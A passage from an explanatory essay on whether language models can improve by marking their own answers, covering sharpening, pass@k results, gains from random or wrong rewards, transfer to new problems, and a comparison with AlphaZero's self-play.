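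In practice, text about related bacteria might make 37 degrees more likely, and a model could use that. It could also design an experiment to settle the question, but someone would have to run it, and the result would come from outside the model.

### The sharpening account

Huang and colleagues describe self-improvement as sharpening, which means shifting the model towards responses with a higher self-reward r(y | x). The developer chooses this score, which is computed from the model alone. It could be a response's probability, its answer's share of the vote among sampled responses, or the model's own judgement of it. Sharpening can be useful because of a form of the generation–verification gap, in which a model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response can take an impractical amount of search.

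If training penalises movement away from the original model p with strength β, the ideal result is

p′(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(r(y | x) ÷ β).

When the self-reward is log p(y | x), the trained model's probability for a response is the original probability raised to the power 1 + 1 ÷ β, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three responses probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. With β = 1, the leading response rises to 66 per cent, and with β = 0.1 it rises to 99.6 per cent. The 30 per cent response becomes rarer even if it is the right one. Training never changes the order of the responses, and a response that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero.

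Huang and colleagues also study how many samples the method needs. If the model's favourite response has a probability of 2 per cent, it appears about once in 50 samples. They prove that when favourite responses are common enough, fine-tuning on the best of many samples reaches them about as efficiently as any method of its kind can in the worst case. Under stronger assumptions, reinforcement learning that explores unusual responses can need far fewer samples. None of these theorems implies that the favourite response is correct.

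This is an empirical question. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one. This always beat picking a response at random, and right responses tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. But the method sometimes did worse than taking the most probable token at each step. With GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, it favoured short responses that skipped the reasoning. Voting generally brought larger gains.

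For most questions, at least one of the 50 responses was right. On four of the six tasks, this is only weak evidence that the models already had the answers, because the questions offered only a few options and 50 random guesses would almost always have included the right one. The result is more informative for the two mathematics tasks.

In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, training on other problems corrected some of a model's wrong votes. Sharpening each question separately also can't explain this, because something had carried over between problems, although the right answers may already have been close to winning the vote.

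### One attempt against many

If training only moves probability between answers the model could already give, the original model should solve the same problems when it has enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They sample n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and average

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

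where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A problem that a model solves in 2 per cent of attempts has a pass@1 of 2 per cent but a pass@256 of 99.4. Suppose training raises half of such problems to 80 per cent and lowers the rest to zero. Pass@1 rises to 40 per cent, while pass@256 falls to 50.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models trained with an answer key or unit tests. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, then the percentage solved within 256 attempts.

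| Training steps | Training problems | New problems from the same source | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

The model's success rate on a single attempt rose greatly, but the range of problems it could solve shrank slightly. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a related model solved 23 before training and 19 afterwards, and all 19 were among the original 23. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning raised the success rate for every number of attempts, because that reasoning came from outside the model being trained.

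A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the hardest problems solved, and judged that most had at least one valid solution. But one of the two solutions they print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The final answer of 73 is right only because the two errors cancel. Pass@k can therefore overstate what a base model can work out. Luck is much less of a problem in programming, where a solution must pass every test, and Yue and colleagues found the same trend there. On one range of about 50 programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one the original missed.

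Later evidence is mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right after it. The original model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Yet when the researchers continued a training run for 2,000 steps after it seemed to have levelled off, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. They interpret the rise as a modest gain in reasoning on top of a larger gain in formatting.

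*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems with correct rewards, and the model surpassed the best of 16 attempts by its original version, but a Llama model did not. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed clearly ahead of their original versions at up to 16 attempts, while a smaller model's lead narrowed as the number of attempts grew. Sixteen attempts are too few to rule out the originals catching up, because in Yue and colleagues' experiments the original models often caught up only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

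*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) allowed 64 attempts, each with up to five rounds of searching for information. In each of two categories of question, the model solved five problems after reinforcement learning that it had not solved before, and failed one that it had. This is some evidence that the training widened the range of problems the model could solve, but the numbers are small, and a model that searches also receives information from outside.

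*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary training has trouble widening the range of problems a model can solve. If none of the model's attempts at a problem is correct, there is no success to reinforce, so the problems that most need new reasoning provide no training signal. The paper proposes separating problems that are barely within the model's reach from those it solves easily or never, and training in stages.

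Majority voting works less well on problems the model can barely solve. Suppose that in 64 attempts a model gets the right answer once, and its most common answer is a wrong one that appears ten times. Training with an answer key rewards the right answer and makes it more common, whereas training on the majority vote rewards the wrong answer and makes the right one even rarer. Evidence that reinforcement learning with an answer key can extend the range of problems a model solves therefore doesn't show that self-marking can do the same.

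### Gains from random rewards

A rise in single-attempt accuracy may be weak evidence about the reward that produced it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, with five rewards. The random reward gave each response 1 or 0 by coin toss. To reward wrong answers, they kept only the problems on which the model's majority vote was wrong and rewarded responses that matched the vote.

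| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The coin toss contained no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had whatever produced that gain. Shao and colleagues point to its habit of writing its reasoning as computer code, without running it. Responses with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for those without. Training on the flawed rewards increased the share with code from 65 to over 90 per cent. But if both accuracies had stayed the same, even using code every time would have added only 11.5 points, so the increase in code use would explain at most about half of the coin-toss gain.

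Random rewards should push a response's probability up as often as down. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20 per cent increase, a token at 10 per cent reaches it at 12 per cent, and further upward pushes have no effect. A token at 90 per cent would have to reach an impossible 108 per cent, so the limit never blocks upward pushes on it. On balance, random rewards therefore favour what the model already tends to write.

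*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two competing explanations for the gains from training on random rewards. The first is that the model may have already seen the test, since it could complete 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. The second is that the gains may depend on how strong the model is, because other researchers calculate that clipping is too weak to matter and find gains in other model families. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), one of the studies in this dispute, finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how concentrated the model's probabilities are.

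The effect of these rewards depends on the starting model. The same rewards did little for most Llama and OLMo models in Shao and colleagues' tests, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that flawed rewards helped a Llama model on only two of its tasks. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two models trained on identical responses and coin-toss rewards changed by different amounts. The paper suggests that random updates help when the prompt already leads the model to do something useful, because some updates will happen to reinforce that behaviour.

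This weakens many claims for self-marking, including some of the best results for voting, which used the same Qwen models and MATH-500. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, voting beat the coin toss by less than 6 points. They also tried Zuo and colleagues' voting method on other model families and often saw no gain, although Zuo and colleagues had reported clear gains for a Llama model. The votes are informative, but to measure how much they contribute, a developer would need to train a second copy of the model on coin tosses and compare the two.

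Comparing against a good prompt takes even less compute. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, reviewing claims of this kind, argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt. Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to the prompt's format, so leaving out the usual instruction to box the answer can lower the starting score and exaggerate the improvement.

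### Carrying over to new questions

Gains carry over to new problems of a similar kind, at least at first. In Yue and colleagues' table, the first 150 steps added 16.2 points on the training problems and 14.9 on new problems from the same source. The next 300 steps added 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the new ones and 1.9 on MATH-500. Early training probably brought out abilities that apply to many problems, and later training mostly improved the model on the problems it kept seeing. The training used an answer key, so mistaken votes can't have caused the smaller later gains on new problems.

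In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the gains depended heavily on the test. On AIME 2024, the coin toss and the wrong answers each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct answers. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended, the flawed rewards and voting changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct answers had a clear advantage. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that random or wrong rewards produced at most small, unstable gains on its newly generated arithmetic problems.

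There is less evidence about whether gains transfer to a different kind of task. The model that learned to search for information got neither better nor worse on MATH-500. PaLM's gains from training on its own majority answers extended beyond mathematics, but its training questions covered a similar range. None of these experiments tests whether training a model on checkable subjects makes its answers in history or moral philosophy more accurate. It is hard to see how anyone could measure this in philosophy.

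### Who decides the winner

AlphaZero surpassed human play at Go. The first version of AlphaGo, an earlier program, started from records of human games and improved from there. AlphaZero started without any human games and, as Shulman told Patel, produced better training data than human games could provide, because no human plays that well. It also played against itself, so its opponent was always equally strong. This made it easier to tell good moves from bad ones than if it had always won or always lost.

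Yue and colleagues see two differences between training a model to play Go and training a language model. First, there are vastly more possible responses than moves in Go, so a language model that started from nothing would almost never write a correct one. Second, language models start from pretraining on human text, which solves this problem but also keeps the model close to that text, since most responses far from it are nonsense and get no reward.

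The source of the reward is an even bigger difference for self-marking. AlphaZero's network estimated who was winning during a game, which is a kind of plausibility judgement, but the rules determined the actual winner, and training corrected the estimates towards that result. The rules also applied to positions no person had ever reached, and nothing the network learned could change them. When a language model marks itself, its most frequent answer or its own verdict replaces the rules, and both change as the model is trained.

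This also affects which problems are useful for training. A close game of Go has as definite a winner as a one-sided one, so AlphaZero could learn from evenly matched games without the results being any less accurate. When a model writes its own questions, however, its votes are least reliable on the questions where they are evenly split.

Checking answers to related questions for consistency is somewhat closer to using the rules of Go, because a program can apply the laws of logic regardless of the model's opinion. But those laws usually establish only that two answers can't both be right. Knowing only that both players can't have won a game of Go would not have been enough to train AlphaZero. Equations and formal proofs are exceptions because a program can fully check a proposed solution or proof, so a model could keep improving at them well past the people whose text it learned from, provided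 it sometimes finds a correct answer to reinforce.
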